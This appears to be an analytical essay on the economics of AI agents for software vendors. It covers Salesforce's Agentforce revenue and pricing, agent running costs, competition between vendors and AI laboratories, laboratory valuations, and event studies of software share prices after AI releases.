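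Contracted revenue is less encouraging. At the end of October, Salesforce had $33.6 billion due within the next twelve months, up 14 percent, but it expects that growth to slow to 9 percent in the current quarter. Analysts had hoped for 11 percent, Wheatley reports. Most of the slowdown probably comes from Informatica, which no longer adds to growth.

The same figures also cast doubt on Benioff's claim that customers are signing longer contracts. Total contracted revenue was $65.3 billion, up 10 percent, according to Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026). Subtracting the part due within a year leaves $31.7 billion for later years, only 5 or 6 percent more than the roughly $30 billion a year earlier. If customers were committing for much longer, this later part should have grown faster than the part due within a year, but it grew more slowly. The timing of large renewals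 and the length of Informatica's contracts could distort the comparison, but the published totals do not yet support the claim.

### What Salesforce earns from agents

Salesforce reported Agentforce's annual recurring revenue to investors for four quarters. The October 2025 figure comes from Alpha Spread and the April 2026 figure from Faisal.

| End of quarter | Agentforce recurring revenue | Increase in the quarter |
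| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $540 million | – |
| January 2026 | $800 million | $260 million |
| April 2026 | about $1.2 billion | about $400 million |
| July 2026 | more than $1.5 billion | about $300 million |
| October 2026 | not published | – |

The July figure was about 3.5 percent of that quarter's annualized subscription revenue. Salesforce had widened the definition that quarter to include Slackbot, its assistant in Slack, and Headless 360, which lets agents use Salesforce without its user interface. As Faisal notes, the figure was still rising when Salesforce stopped publishing it, but even with these additions, the increase was apparently smaller than in the quarter before.

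Investors now have a usage figure instead. Salesforce counts "agentic work units," meaning tasks its agents complete, and reported 7.2 billion for the quarter to October, up from a recalculated 4 billion. Usage says little about income. In the quarter to July the number of units grew by 97 percent while recurring revenue grew by about 25 percent, so revenue per unit fell by more than a third:

**1.25 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 0.63**

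Cheaper tasks, free trials and allowances included in other subscriptions could all explain the fall. None of these is necessarily bad for Salesforce, but investors who expect revenue to rise with usage will be disappointed if the fall continues.

Agents account for only 3.5 percent of Salesforce's revenue, but they may have supplied more than a third of its recent growth in subscription revenue. Excluding Informatica, subscription revenue grew by $690 million between the quarter to July 2025 and the same quarter of 2026. Over that period, Agentforce's annual recurring revenue rose by about $1.06 billion, or $265 million a quarter. By this estimate, all other subscriptions together grew by about 4 percent. That figure includes price increases and new products, so ordinary seats are unlikely to have grown quickly.

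The split between agent and seat revenue is uncertain because some agent revenue may be money that customers used to pay for plain seats. It has also become harder to check because Salesforce (2026) now divides its revenue into "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other," and "Agentforce Apps" includes sales and support programs sold by the seat.

Customers seem less enthusiastic than the growth rates suggest. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reported in August that many customers were unsure whether their data was ready for agents. The slow start leaves Salesforce with little agent revenue to replace lost seats, but it also means that their agents are probably not yet doing enough work to make many seats unnecessary.

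### Charging by use and by result

Usage-based pricing charges the customer for each step an agent takes or for the computing power it uses, while outcome-based pricing charges only when the agent finishes the job. *AI agents at Dreamforce 2026* (Knight, 2026) reports that Salesforce tied the price of its agents to business results at its annual conference in September. The company has also used other pricing methods.

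Salesforce first sold Agentforce in October 2024 for $2 per conversation. In May 2025 it added per-action pricing for tasks such as looking up an order or updating a record. Customers could buy 100,000 credits for $500, and a standard action used 20 credits, or 10 cents. In 2023, the software company Intercom had instead charged for results, at 99 cents for each conversation its support agent Fin resolved.

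The two price lists divide the risk between customer and vendor differently. Suppose a company receives 20,000 support requests a month and its vendor spends 3 cents on computing for each action the agent takes. In an easy month, the agent needs four actions per request and resolves half of the requests. In a hard month, after a confusing product launch, it needs ten actions per request and resolves 40 percent.

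| | Easy month | Hard month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bill at 10 cents per action | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Bill at 99 cents per resolution | $9,900 | $7,920 |
| Vendor's computing cost | $2,400 | $6,000 |
| Vendor's gross margin, per action | 70% | 70% |
| Vendor's gross margin, per resolution | 76% | 24% |

If the vendor charges per action, the customer pays two and a half times as much in the hard month and gets worse service. Under per-resolution pricing, the customer's bill falls and the vendor's margin collapses. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to make its agent efficient when it charges for results, but earns more from an agent that takes unnecessary actions when it charges for each one.

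Unpredictable bills are already a common complaint about AI. Chen (2026), in *Agentforce ARR Tops 200% as Salesforce Stock Falls 3%*, cites a February survey of 500 finance leaders in which 79 percent of companies had overspent on AI in the past year. In a September survey by the Futurum Group, 46.9 percent were over their AI budget. DoiT, which commissioned the first survey, sells tools for controlling cloud costs and benefits when companies worry about them. Both surveys cover AI spending in general, so they don't show how much of the overspending was on software vendors' agents.

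When a vendor charges for results, it and the buyer have to agree on what counts as a result. Fin treated a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. The second test can't distinguish someone who got an answer from someone who gave up in frustration and phoned the company the next day. The buyer could insist on paying only for confirmed resolutions, but satisfied customers often don't confirm, so the vendor would do much of its work for free.

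Klein and Wieczorek treat the cost of checking an agent's work as decisive, and it also affects which jobs suit this kind of pricing. The cost stays low if a company can reuse the same test and rises if the work of several suppliers has to fit together. Support requests are numerous and alike, so one definition of success can cover thousands of them. A $2 million sale may involve a salesperson, two agents from different vendors and a price cut, and nobody can say how much of the sale was due to either agent.

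The prices also determine how much work agents would have to do to replace the revenue from lost seats. In the example of the customer that cut 200 seats, the vendor needed $384,000 a year from agents. At 99 cents per resolved conversation, that is about 388,000 conversations a year, or eight per working day for each lost seat. At 10 cents per action, it is 80 actions per working day for each lost seat. Both volumes are plausible for a support department, where an employee may well handle more than eight requests a day, but much less plausible for a finance team that closes its books once a month.

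### How much agents cost to run

The example assumed a 50 percent gross margin on agents, compared with 80 percent on seats. One reason the margin on agents might be so much lower is that they use more tokens. In a sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026, Borri and colleagues found that the average agent request took about 48,000 tokens and the average coding request about 61,000, while other requests averaged about 9,500. At the same price per token, an agent request costs about five times as much as these other requests. Prices per token differ widely between models, and the AI laboratories set many of them, so a vendor controls only part of this cost.

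Salesforce doesn't publish a margin for agents, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. The cost of providing subscriptions rose from 17.0 percent of subscription revenue in the quarter ending July 2025 to 18.7 percent a year later. A little over a third of the increase comes from amortization, the accounting charge that spreads the price of acquired technology over several years. The estimate can exclude this charge because it isn't for computing power.

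The other costs were still about $158 million higher than they would have been if everything except the year's new agent revenue had kept its old cost ratio. If agents caused all of that, the $265 million of new quarterly agent revenue had a gross margin of about 40 percent:

**1 − 158 ÷ 265 ≈ 0.40**

The true margin may be higher, because Informatica also added data center and support costs. Salesforce may also have spent computing power on AI features that it gives away, which would make the agents it sells more profitable than estimated. Still, the estimate is closer to 50 percent than to the margin on ordinary seats, so the assumption in the example doesn't look too pessimistic.

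So far Salesforce has absorbed the cost. Its operating margin rose to 22.8 percent in the quarter to October from 21.3 percent a year earlier, according to Xinhua, so it saved more on other expenses than it lost on delivery. It can keep doing this only as long as it finds more to cut in sales, administration or development.

### Salesforce's partial return to seats

Salesforce has since moved partly back to charging per user. The editions it introduced in September 2026 are priced that way and include credits for agents, and Faisal writes that the company increasingly bundles agents into the licenses customers already buy. The 500,000 credits at the low end of these editions would have cost $2,500 at 2025 list prices.

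The arrangement suits buyers who want to know what next year's bill will be. It suits Salesforce because a fixed allowance limits how much computing power a customer can use without paying extra, and because a finance department finds it harder to cancel agents that come with software its staff need. But it ties Salesforce's agent revenue to the number of human users again. If agents become good enough to replace a fifth of those users, Salesforce loses both those seats and the agent fees included in them.

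Upgrades could still make up the difference. The higher editions cost at least 60 percent more, so in the example each upgraded seat would bring in another $720 a year. The vendor would have to upgrade 333 of the remaining 800 seats, or 42 percent, to recover the $240,000 of lost revenue. If the gross margin on the extra revenue were 50 percent, it would have to upgrade 533 seats, or 67 percent, to recover the lost gross profit.

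Salesforce says bookings of its premium editions more than doubled between the quarters ending in April and July, but from a low base. CRN put the share of sales and service users on these editions at 5 percent. In the example, that share would be 40 seats bringing in $28,800 a year, about an eighth of the revenue the vendor lost.

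## Who will earn the money: software vendors or AI laboratories?

When a Salesforce agent uses Claude to answer a request, part of what the customer pays goes to Anthropic, which also sells its own agents. AI could save employers a lot of money on office work and still leave the vendor, the laboratory or both with little of it. How the savings are split depends on which of the three has something the others need and can't get elsewhere.

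### Scarce assets

In 1986 the economist David Teece explained why companies that develop a valuable technology often see others profit from it. To make money from an invention, a company usually needs what Teece called complementary assets, such as factories or a distribution network. If competitors can copy the invention but few companies own the complementary assets, those few can take much of the profit. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) applies Teece's argument to AI.

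Suppose an agent saves a company $100,000 a year after computing costs. The agent needs a good model and the company's customer records, which are stored in a vendor's software. The saving could go to the AI laboratory that supplies the model, to the software vendor, or to the company itself.

| | Several laboratories offer a good enough model | Only one laboratory does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company can move its records cheaply | The company keeps most of the saving | The laboratory takes most of it |
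| Moving the records is expensive | The vendor takes most of it | The vendor and the laboratory bargain over it |

Vendors and laboratories each control some of the assets that office agents need, and each asset could become less scarce.

| Asset | Who controls it | What could make it less scarce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier models | Laboratories | Rival and open-weight models |
| Computing capacity | Laboratories and cloud companies | New data centers |
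| Customers' records and rules | Vendors | Agents that make moving them cheaper |
| Sales staff and existing contracts | Vendors | Consultants who sell for laboratories |
| Customers' trust | Mostly vendors | Years of reliable work by agents |
| Screens that employees know | Vendors | Instructions in ordinary language |

The last asset is probably the weakest. Dubach reports that Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, argues that trained users no longer protect a vendor once they can tell a program what they want.

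The laboratories already pay for distribution. Peterson reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud companies' online marketplaces, which kept about 16 percent of those sales as fees. Anthropic has also committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will install its systems at customers' offices. A software vendor that has served customers for 20 years has less need to buy this access.

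### Competitors that are also suppliers

Anthropic's January 30, 2026 plugins looked like competition for software vendors. Its February 24 plugins work through the vendors' own products, so they looked like an offer of partnership. They also gave companies more control over how employees used them, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. The partners included FactSet and LegalZoom, whose shares had fallen steeply earlier that month. Docusign (2026) announced that businesses could draft, send and manage agreements by typing requests in Cowork.

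The February 24 release also included features that compete with Anthropic's partners. VentureBeat lists ready-made templates for financial analysis and equity research alongside the FactSet connection. An analyst could use them to do work in Cowork that she used to do on FactSet's screens, while FactSet supplied the data. *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work* (Bousquette, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected Cowork to become the "central brain" through which office workers use AI. If it does, Anthropic's partners keep their data business but lose much of their direct contact with users.

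OpenAI began competing with the vendors for distribution. In early February it introduced Frontier, a platform for building and supervising agents that work across a company's existing programs. On February 23 it announced that McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini would help sell and install Frontier. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* that Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow depend on the same kind of firms to bring their products to large customers. The vendors have not lost the consultants, who can earn fees from both sides, but now have to share them with OpenAI.

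Software vendors and AI laboratories worked more closely together during the year. On August 26, Salesforce (2026) and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, which began with a plugin that gives Claude 37 prepared sales skills, such as reviewing the state of a deal. Claude's actions go through Salesforce, which applies the customer's rules to them. Claude also became the default model in Slack, and Anthropic named Salesforce its preferred customer relationship software. The two companies now supply and buy from each other while also competing.

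The latest partnership, ChatGPTforce, dates from December 2. Salesforce (2026) says employees can update records by talking to ChatGPT and can hand continuing work to "dots," OpenAI's personal agents, which watch important accounts around the clock. OpenAI adds that Salesforce will build more products with OpenAI's models. Salesforce's customers can also send OpenAI purchase data to better target ads in ChatGPT, and OpenAI earns the money from those ads.

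Salesforce faces the risk Nadella described, that customers will replace its database once agents handle everything above it. An employee who has spent two years talking to ChatGPT may not notice that the database has changed.

### How a supplier could favor its own product

A laboratory that sells models to a vendor and also competes with it has a reason to treat that vendor badly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models this as vertical foreclosure, in which a supplier uses its control of an input to weaken rivals in the market for the finished product. The laboratory can do this without raising its price, by giving the rival slower responses, lower usage limits or fewer features.

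Suppose a vendor serves 1,000 customers using a laboratory's model. The laboratory earns $10 a year per customer from selling the vendor access to the model, or $10,000 in total. It would earn $50 a year from each customer who switched to the laboratory's own agent. If the laboratory slows the vendor's service, 100 customers switch. Its annual profit then rises to $14,000 if the vendor stays, but falls to $5,000 if the vendor moves its remaining business to another laboratory. Slowing the service therefore raises the laboratory's expected profit only if the chance of losing the vendor is below about 44 percent.

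Besanson's condition for worse service to rivals has the same two sides:

**α × m × s × [(1 − s) + s′] > p × ρ × η ÷ q**

The left side is the gain from customers who switch to the laboratory's own application. It grows with the model's importance to the application's quality (α) and the profit on each sale (m). The laboratory's market share is s, and each rival's is s′. The right side is the loss of model sales, which depends on the price of access (p), the probability that a rival uses the laboratory's model (ρ), how strongly that probability responds to service quality (η), and the quality the rival gets (q).

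Besanson's estimate of the size of the effect is less convincing. The paper puts the gap in service quality for Google at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap should equal the left side minus the right side, because the paper sets the remaining cost parameter to 1. But with the paper's own inputs for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side can't exceed 0.084 at any market share. The published sizes therefore don't follow from the model, although the direction of each effect does.

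A laboratory can also favor itself when its assistant chooses between tools. If an employee asks ChatGPT for a list of deals at risk, ChatGPT might use Salesforce's agent or do the analysis itself, and she may never learn which. Besanson expects more of this bias where users aren't very attentive and outsiders can't easily check. As more people reach business software through ChatGPT and Claude, this bias may threaten vendors more than slow service, which their engineers can measure.

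The third method is for a laboratory to withhold its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview to about 12 partners. The restriction is poor evidence of favoritism, because Anthropic cited safety reasons and the partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft.

The danger may also grow with time. In a two-period version of the model, the laboratory treats everyone equally until rivals have built their products around its AI models. It then worsens their service, stopping just short of the point where leaving would be worth the cost. Good treatment of rivals in 2026 is therefore only limited evidence that a laboratory will treat them well in 2029.

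Programming tools are the closest existing test of whether AI laboratories will favor their own products over those of vendors that use their models. Cursor and Replit use Anthropic's models and compete with Claude Code, but Besanson found no public evidence as of April that Anthropic favored its own product. Vendors can also favor their own products. Salesforce decides how easily outside agents reach its customers' records, and it sells a competing product, Agentforce.

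### What limits a laboratory's power

A vendor that can switch models quickly faces little threat from any one AI laboratory. Software that passes requests to different laboratories makes switching easier, and Salesforce already uses models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft, long OpenAI's closest partner, added Claude to its Copilot assistant in March 2026. Besanson attributes such openness partly to competition and partly to pressure from regulators.

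No laboratory dominates the market for agent platforms. Among 162 companies that named their main platform in an August survey, 33 percent chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic (Marshall, 2026). Of the companies that installed OpenAI's platform, 69 percent made it their main one, which suggests that some customers do settle on one supplier. That figure comes from only 75 companies, though, and a company may still be able to leave its main platform.

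Open-weight models also limit what laboratories can charge, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. If one of these models is good enough for sorting support requests, a laboratory can't charge much more for that work than it costs to run the open-weight model. Peterson suggests this pressure may stay modest, because running a model for many customers still takes data centers and skilled staff, and because the companies that release such models may stop once they catch up with the leaders.

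Prices already appear to be under pressure. On the cloud platform Vercel, the number of tokens used with OpenAI's models nearly doubled from June to July 2026, but the value of that usage at list prices rose by only about 15 percent, so the average price per token must have fallen by roughly 40 percent. OpenAI may have cut its prices, or customers may have moved to its cheaper models, but either way it earned much less per token.

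Customers also resist high bills. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far," according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

### What the laboratories' valuations require

Investors have priced the AI laboratories as if they will earn a lot of money. OpenAI raised funds in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic in May at $965 billion. Peterson works backward from these valuations to find the yearly revenue each company would need in the tenth year, around 2036, to justify them.

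The calculation starts from annual sales of $24 billion at OpenAI and $47 billion at Anthropic. Sales grow at a constant rate for ten years, and cash flow grows by 2 percent a year after that. The cash margin, the percentage of sales left after all costs and investment, starts at minus 10 percent and rises steadily to its final level.

| Return investors require | Final cash margin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined revenue in year ten |
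| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 25% | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |

Peterson treats $2.79 trillion as the reference case and $733 billion as the optimistic one. To reach the higher figure, OpenAI would have to grow by 49 percent a year for ten years and Anthropic by 41 percent. For the lower one they would need 31 and 23 percent. About three quarters of the value in the reference case comes from cash flow after year ten. In billions of dollars, OpenAI's part of that is:

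**1,321 × 0.25 × 1.02 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02) ÷ 1.15¹⁰ ≈ 640**

Faster growth since then changes the requirement little. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a yearly pace of $67 billion. Even doubling both companies' starting sales would lower the requirement in the reference case by only 2 to 3 percent. Higher valuations matter much more. At the valuations discussed in press reports in the autumn, $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the requirement rises to $5.37 trillion in the reference case and $1.41 trillion in the optimistic one.

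The share prices in the AI laboratories' financing rounds may overstate what investors think the businesses are worth. New investors often receive preferred shares with extra protections, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares gives too high a valuation. Some investors also profit from selling computing power to the laboratories, which gives them another reason to invest.

### How much could come from software budgets

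Gartner forecasts worldwide software spending of $1.68 trillion in 2027, well below the $2.79 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic would need in the reference case. If that spending grew by 10 percent a year, it would reach about $4.0 trillion by 2036. The two laboratories would then need 70 percent of it in the reference case, but only 19 percent in the optimistic one.

A share of 70 percent is hard to believe, since Google, Microsoft and thousands of vendors will also want some of the money. Even a fifth of all software spending, about $790 billion, would be a remarkable success for the two laboratories. That would meet the optimistic requirement, but in the reference case they would still need $2 trillion from other sources.

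Even in the optimistic case, business applications alone would not comfortably provide the revenue the AI laboratories need. Dubach cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that application software will be a $780 billion market by 2030, growing 13 percent a year, with agents making up more than 60 percent of it. If that growth rate and a 60 percent share held until 2036, agents would bring in about $970 billion, and the laboratories would need the equivalent of three quarters of that.

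Peterson estimates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI $52.8 billion a year. That is only 15 percent of the revenue it needs in the optimistic case and 4 percent in the reference case. Nearly all the rest would have to come from customers who pay by usage.

Most of the missing money would therefore have to come from wages. Dubach cites an estimate from the venture capital firm a16z that white-collar services are worth about $6 trillion a year, compared with $350 billion for business software. Peterson imagines customers spending $5 trillion in 2036 on AI software and services of all kinds, including finished work. OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56 percent of that spending in the reference case and 15 percent in the optimistic one.

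Those percentages make it hard for the laboratories to remain only suppliers. If vendors sold the finished work and spent 20 cents of each dollar on models, even a $10 trillion market would yield only $2 trillion for all the laboratories together. To earn $2.79 trillion, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sell much of the work themselves, in competition with the vendors they now supply. If they were to earn $733 billion instead, they could leave more of the work to their partners.

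Other lines of business are unlikely to fill the gap soon. OpenAI's advertising trial reached $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks, and its finance chief has proposed licenses and payment by results for scientific discoveries. OpenAI also owns stakes in companies that provide services. But Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, produces about $10.9 billion of cash a year, and OpenAI alone would need $330 billion in the reference case. Royalties on new drugs could be worth more, though nobody can estimate them yet.

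### Can investors fear both outcomes?

In early 2026 investors worried both that AI spending would earn poor returns and that AI would destroy software companies. Dubach calls this a paradox and credits Vivek Arya of Bank of America with identifying it. The argument is that both fears can't be right, because if AI tools were replacing business software on a large scale, the companies that built the data centers would be earning a lot of money.

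The argument goes back to a note that Arya's team published on February 3, the day of the steepest falls. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The tech stock free fall doesn’t make any sense, BofA says*, quotes its central claim: "Both outcomes cannot occur at once." The note mainly defended chip shares, which had fallen along with software. It recommended Nvidia and other chip companies and forecast that yearly spending on AI infrastructure would reach $1.2 trillion by 2030. Dubach later used the same reasoning to argue that software shares were too cheap.

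Not everyone at the bank agreed either. Fortune (2026) reported on February 20 that fund managers in Bank of America's survey thought companies were investing too much, for the first time in the survey's history. The bank's US equity strategists expected an "AI air pocket" later in the year.

Lichtenberg's reply is that investors were pricing uncertainty. They didn't have to believe in both outcomes, only to consider each of them possible. Suppose investors see a 30 percent chance that AI spending fails and a separate 30 percent chance that AI ruins software vendors, with no chance of both. If each group of shares is worth 100 in normal times and 40 in its own bad outcome, both should trade at 82:

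**0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82**

Both groups fall by 18 percent without contradiction. The outcome was also uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank had been telling clients for months that nobody truly knew who the long-term winners would be.

A stronger objection is that both fears can come true at once. Arya's argument assumes that a technology useful enough to replace software must also be profitable for its suppliers, but competition can pass the gain to customers instead.

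Suppose a company spends $150 on wages and $100 on software for a task, and the software costs the vendor $20 to supply. An AI agent then cuts the wages to $40. The agent costs a laboratory $30 to run, and because several laboratories offer equally good agents, the company pays only $32 for it. The company can now threaten to leave its software vendor, so it negotiates the software bill down to $50.

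| | Before agents | With agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's total cost | $250 | $122 |
| The vendor's gross profit | $80 | $30 |
| The laboratory's profit before the cost of data centers | – | $2 |

AI has halved the customer's cost and reduced the software vendor's profit by more than 60 percent. But revenue of $2 per task may never cover the cost of the data centers. If it doesn't, the spending on them fails as an investment and only customers gain.

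The laboratories' contracts make such a price war more likely, because a laboratory with spare capacity it must pay for anyway loses less by selling it cheaply than by leaving it idle. Anthropic had at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations, about 80 percent of which it can't cancel or must pay regardless of use, according to a Reuters report that Peterson cites. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion after the company's October filing.

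Arya's argument is stronger for chipmakers than for laboratories. Widespread use of agents requires a lot of chips, and a chipmaker gets paid when a data center is built, whether or not the laboratory using it ever makes a profit. But the orders continue only while someone is willing to finance them. If laboratories earn too little to repay their investors, chip sales can drop even as AI use keeps growing.

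Shares in chipmakers and in vendors such as Salesforce and Adobe had fallen by late November, roughly as one would expect if competition were passing the gains to customers, although tighter credit would also have hurt chipmakers. Anthropic's accounts fit this theory less well, because its adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the third quarter means that competition had not yet pushed its prices down to cost. That margin was still far below the 25 percent cash margin in Peterson's reference case.

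## What share-price moves after AI releases prove

Anthropic released its Cowork plugins on a Friday, and software shares fell steeply the following Tuesday. CNN (2026) reported that the launch "sent software stocks into a spiral," and many people have cited the fall as evidence that agents threaten software companies. But shares also fall on days without AI news, and even a fall caused by AI news shows only what investors came to believe. Economists use event studies to separate the part of a price move that the wider market explains from the part that needs another explanation.

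### How an event study works

The researcher first picks a period of ordinary trading before the event, called the estimation window, and measures how the share usually moves with the market. This gives an expected return for any day:

**expected return = α + β × market return**

Here β is how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market doesn't move. The researcher uses the same α and β to calculate the expected return for each day around the event. Each day's abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and the sum of these is the cumulative abnormal return.

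Suppose a software vendor has an α of 0.05 percent a day and a β of 1.2, and an AI laboratory releases a competing product.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day before | −0.5% | −0.55% | −1.0% | −0.45% |
| Release day | −1.0% | −1.15% | −6.0% | −4.85% |
| Day after | +0.5% | +0.65% | +1.5% | +0.85% |
| **Total** | **−1.0%** | **−1.05%** | **−5.5%** | **−4.45%** |

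The last step is to compare the total with ordinary noise. If the vendor's abnormal returns typically varied by 1.5 percentage points a day in the estimation window, the three-day total typically varies by 1.5 × √3, or about 2.6 points. Dividing −4.45 by 2.6 gives a t-statistic of −1.7. Researchers usually want a value above 2 or below −2, which chance alone produces about one time in twenty. The three-day result misses that threshold, but the release day alone has a t-statistic of −3.2 and would easily meet it, so the choice of window can determine whether the result is statistically significant.

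The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for February 3, 2026, the Tuesday after the plugin launch. IGV, the software fund, fell 4.6 percent and the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.6 percent. If we assume a β of 1.2 and an α of zero, the market's decline accounts for 1.9 percentage points of the fund's fall and leaves 2.7 unexplained.

The result also depends on the estimation window. IGV lost 15 percent in January, so including that month builds a steep decline into the expected return. If α in the example were −0.30 percent a day instead of 0.05, the vendor's cumulative abnormal return would shrink from −4.45 to −3.40 percent.

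### Which days belong to the event

Measuring share prices from the plugins' release on January 30 to the next trading day, Monday, February 2, misses the large falls. Extending the period to Friday, February 6, includes them, but it also includes February 5, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released a new coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had designed Opus 4.6 for complex business processes as well as coding. Investors who sold that week could have been reacting to any of these products.

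Cowork had been available since January 12. Investors who understood then what it could do had no reason to wait for the plugins, and Intuit's shares fell sharply in the week Cowork was released. A study of the plugin launch will understate how much Cowork worried investors if part of the reaction came in January, and overstate it if investors in early February were mostly reacting to other people's selling.

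Share prices sometimes move days after a release. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model on January 20, 2025. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after early adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. US markets were closed on January 20, so the first trading day after the release was January 21. A three-day window centered on that day ends on January 22 and misses Nvidia's 17 percent fall.

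Prices can also move before a release. Borri and colleagues studied share returns around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026. Companies with high exposure to AI had already begun to outperform those with low exposure before the release date. Leaks and previews could explain this, but so could an earlier release in the same fortnight.

### Products and workforces can point in opposite directions

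*Generative AI Product Displacement Risk* (Green, Li and Papanikolaou, 2026) tests the fear about software products directly. According to Borri and colleagues' labor-market paper, it found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the plugin launch. This fits the idea that investors thought agents could replace products delivered as text, data or code. But the result concerns one launch, and something else these companies share could explain it. Many are technology companies whose value depends on distant profits, and investors had been moving out of technology since October.

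An earlier study, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023), measured a different kind of exposure, which was how much of each company's work generative AI could do. A portfolio that bought shares in companies with highly exposed workforces and sold shares in those with little exposure earned 5 percent in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The gain was larger for companies with more data, and it was separate from the effect of AI on the companies' products. It also varied widely, and some industries lost value, as they would if investors expected new competitors to displace established companies.

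The two kinds of exposure can have opposite effects on one company's profit. Suppose an insurer and a software vendor each spend $300 million a year on work that AI could make 20 percent cheaper, saving each $60 million. The vendor also has $1 billion in revenue at a 78 percent gross margin, and investors expect its customers to spend 10 percent less on its software because of AI. The vendor would then lose $78 million of gross profit, so its yearly profit would fall by $18 million while the insurer's would rise by $60 million. The same AI release could therefore raise the insurer's share price and lower the vendor's.

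AI's effects on a vendor and its customer can also conflict. In a research talk, the Atlanta Fed (2026) distinguishes core tasks, the essential daily work an employer pays for, from supplemental ones. Workers are at higher risk of replacement if AI can do their core tasks. Eisfeldt and her coauthors used the same distinction, and their evidence on hiring and profits after ChatGPT's release suggested that companies were substituting AI for workers. A later version of the study found that exposed companies cut job postings for the affected occupations.

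The ChatGPT result is therefore good news for companies that use a lot of office labor, but it gives little reassurance to shareholders of companies that charge per office worker.

The study of 29 releases measures exposure by share returns instead of products or jobs, and by that measure the average technology company has almost no exposure. Retailers have the most positive exposure, and health companies and makers of food, clothing and other non-durable goods have the most negative. The economists say the average for technology hides positive exposure at chip and infrastructure companies and negative exposure elsewhere in the industry, which would fit investors' fears about software. Two companies in the S&P 500 don't fit that pattern. AppLovin, which sells advertising software to app developers, ranks highest in the index, and the chip designer AMD is among the lowest, so the results are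 weak evidence about the typical software vendor.

### What the returns are compared with

An abnormal return depends on what the return is compared with. Borri and colleagues measured how far the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed the least exposed fifth, from the release day to five trading days later. They repeated the calculation for 36 releases by other developers, such as Mistral and Alibaba. Each row below also adjusts for everything in the rows above it.

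| Return adjusted for | Frontier releases | t-statistic | Other releases | t-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | +1.73% | 3.31 | +0.98% | 2.60 |
| The market | +1.23% | 2.12 | +0.71% | 1.75 |
| Company size and cheapness | +0.73% | 1.37 | +0.43% | 1.37 |
| Profitability and investment | +0.75% | 1.39 | +0.24% | 0.71 |
| Momentum | +0.93% | 1.80 | +0.25% | 0.72 |

Momentum is the tendency of shares that have risen recently to keep rising. The companies with high exposure were more often recent winners and were also more profitable, so part of the reaction to a release may be the ordinary behavior of such shares. After all the adjustments, the effect of a frontier release is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard that allows a one-in-ten chance of a false positive.

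The economists also tried two shorter windows, which makes 15 estimates for frontier releases. Four have a t-statistic above 2, all from calculations that made no adjustment or adjusted only for the market. In the last row, the effect of frontier releases appears 0.68 points larger than that of other releases, but chance could easily explain this difference, since the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.62 points for it.

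A badly chosen benchmark can distort results more than a missing adjustment. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) studied announcements about COBOL, an old programming language that many banks and insurers still depend on. Anthropic had publicized Claude's ability to modernize COBOL code. Cheaper modernization should hurt the service companies that maintain old systems and help the banks that pay them.

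Gong compared eight service companies, including IBM and Accenture, with sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies. Over the three trading days centered on February 24, 2026, the average cumulative abnormal return was −6.39 percent for the service companies and −2.61 percent for the financial companies. Both figures are more than four standard errors from zero. Gong estimated normal returns from the period 120 to 20 trading days before the event.

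The study used the average return of Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake as its benchmark, rather than the return of the whole market. Because these seven companies are measured against their own average, their average abnormal return is about zero, so the study can't show whether software shares fell. The seven also had news of their own. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* shows the software index dropping sharply between February 20 and 24. The index then partly recovered on news of Anthropic's partnerships with Salesforce, Intuit and others. On the day of that recovery, IBM would have had a negative abnormal return even if its share price had not moved.

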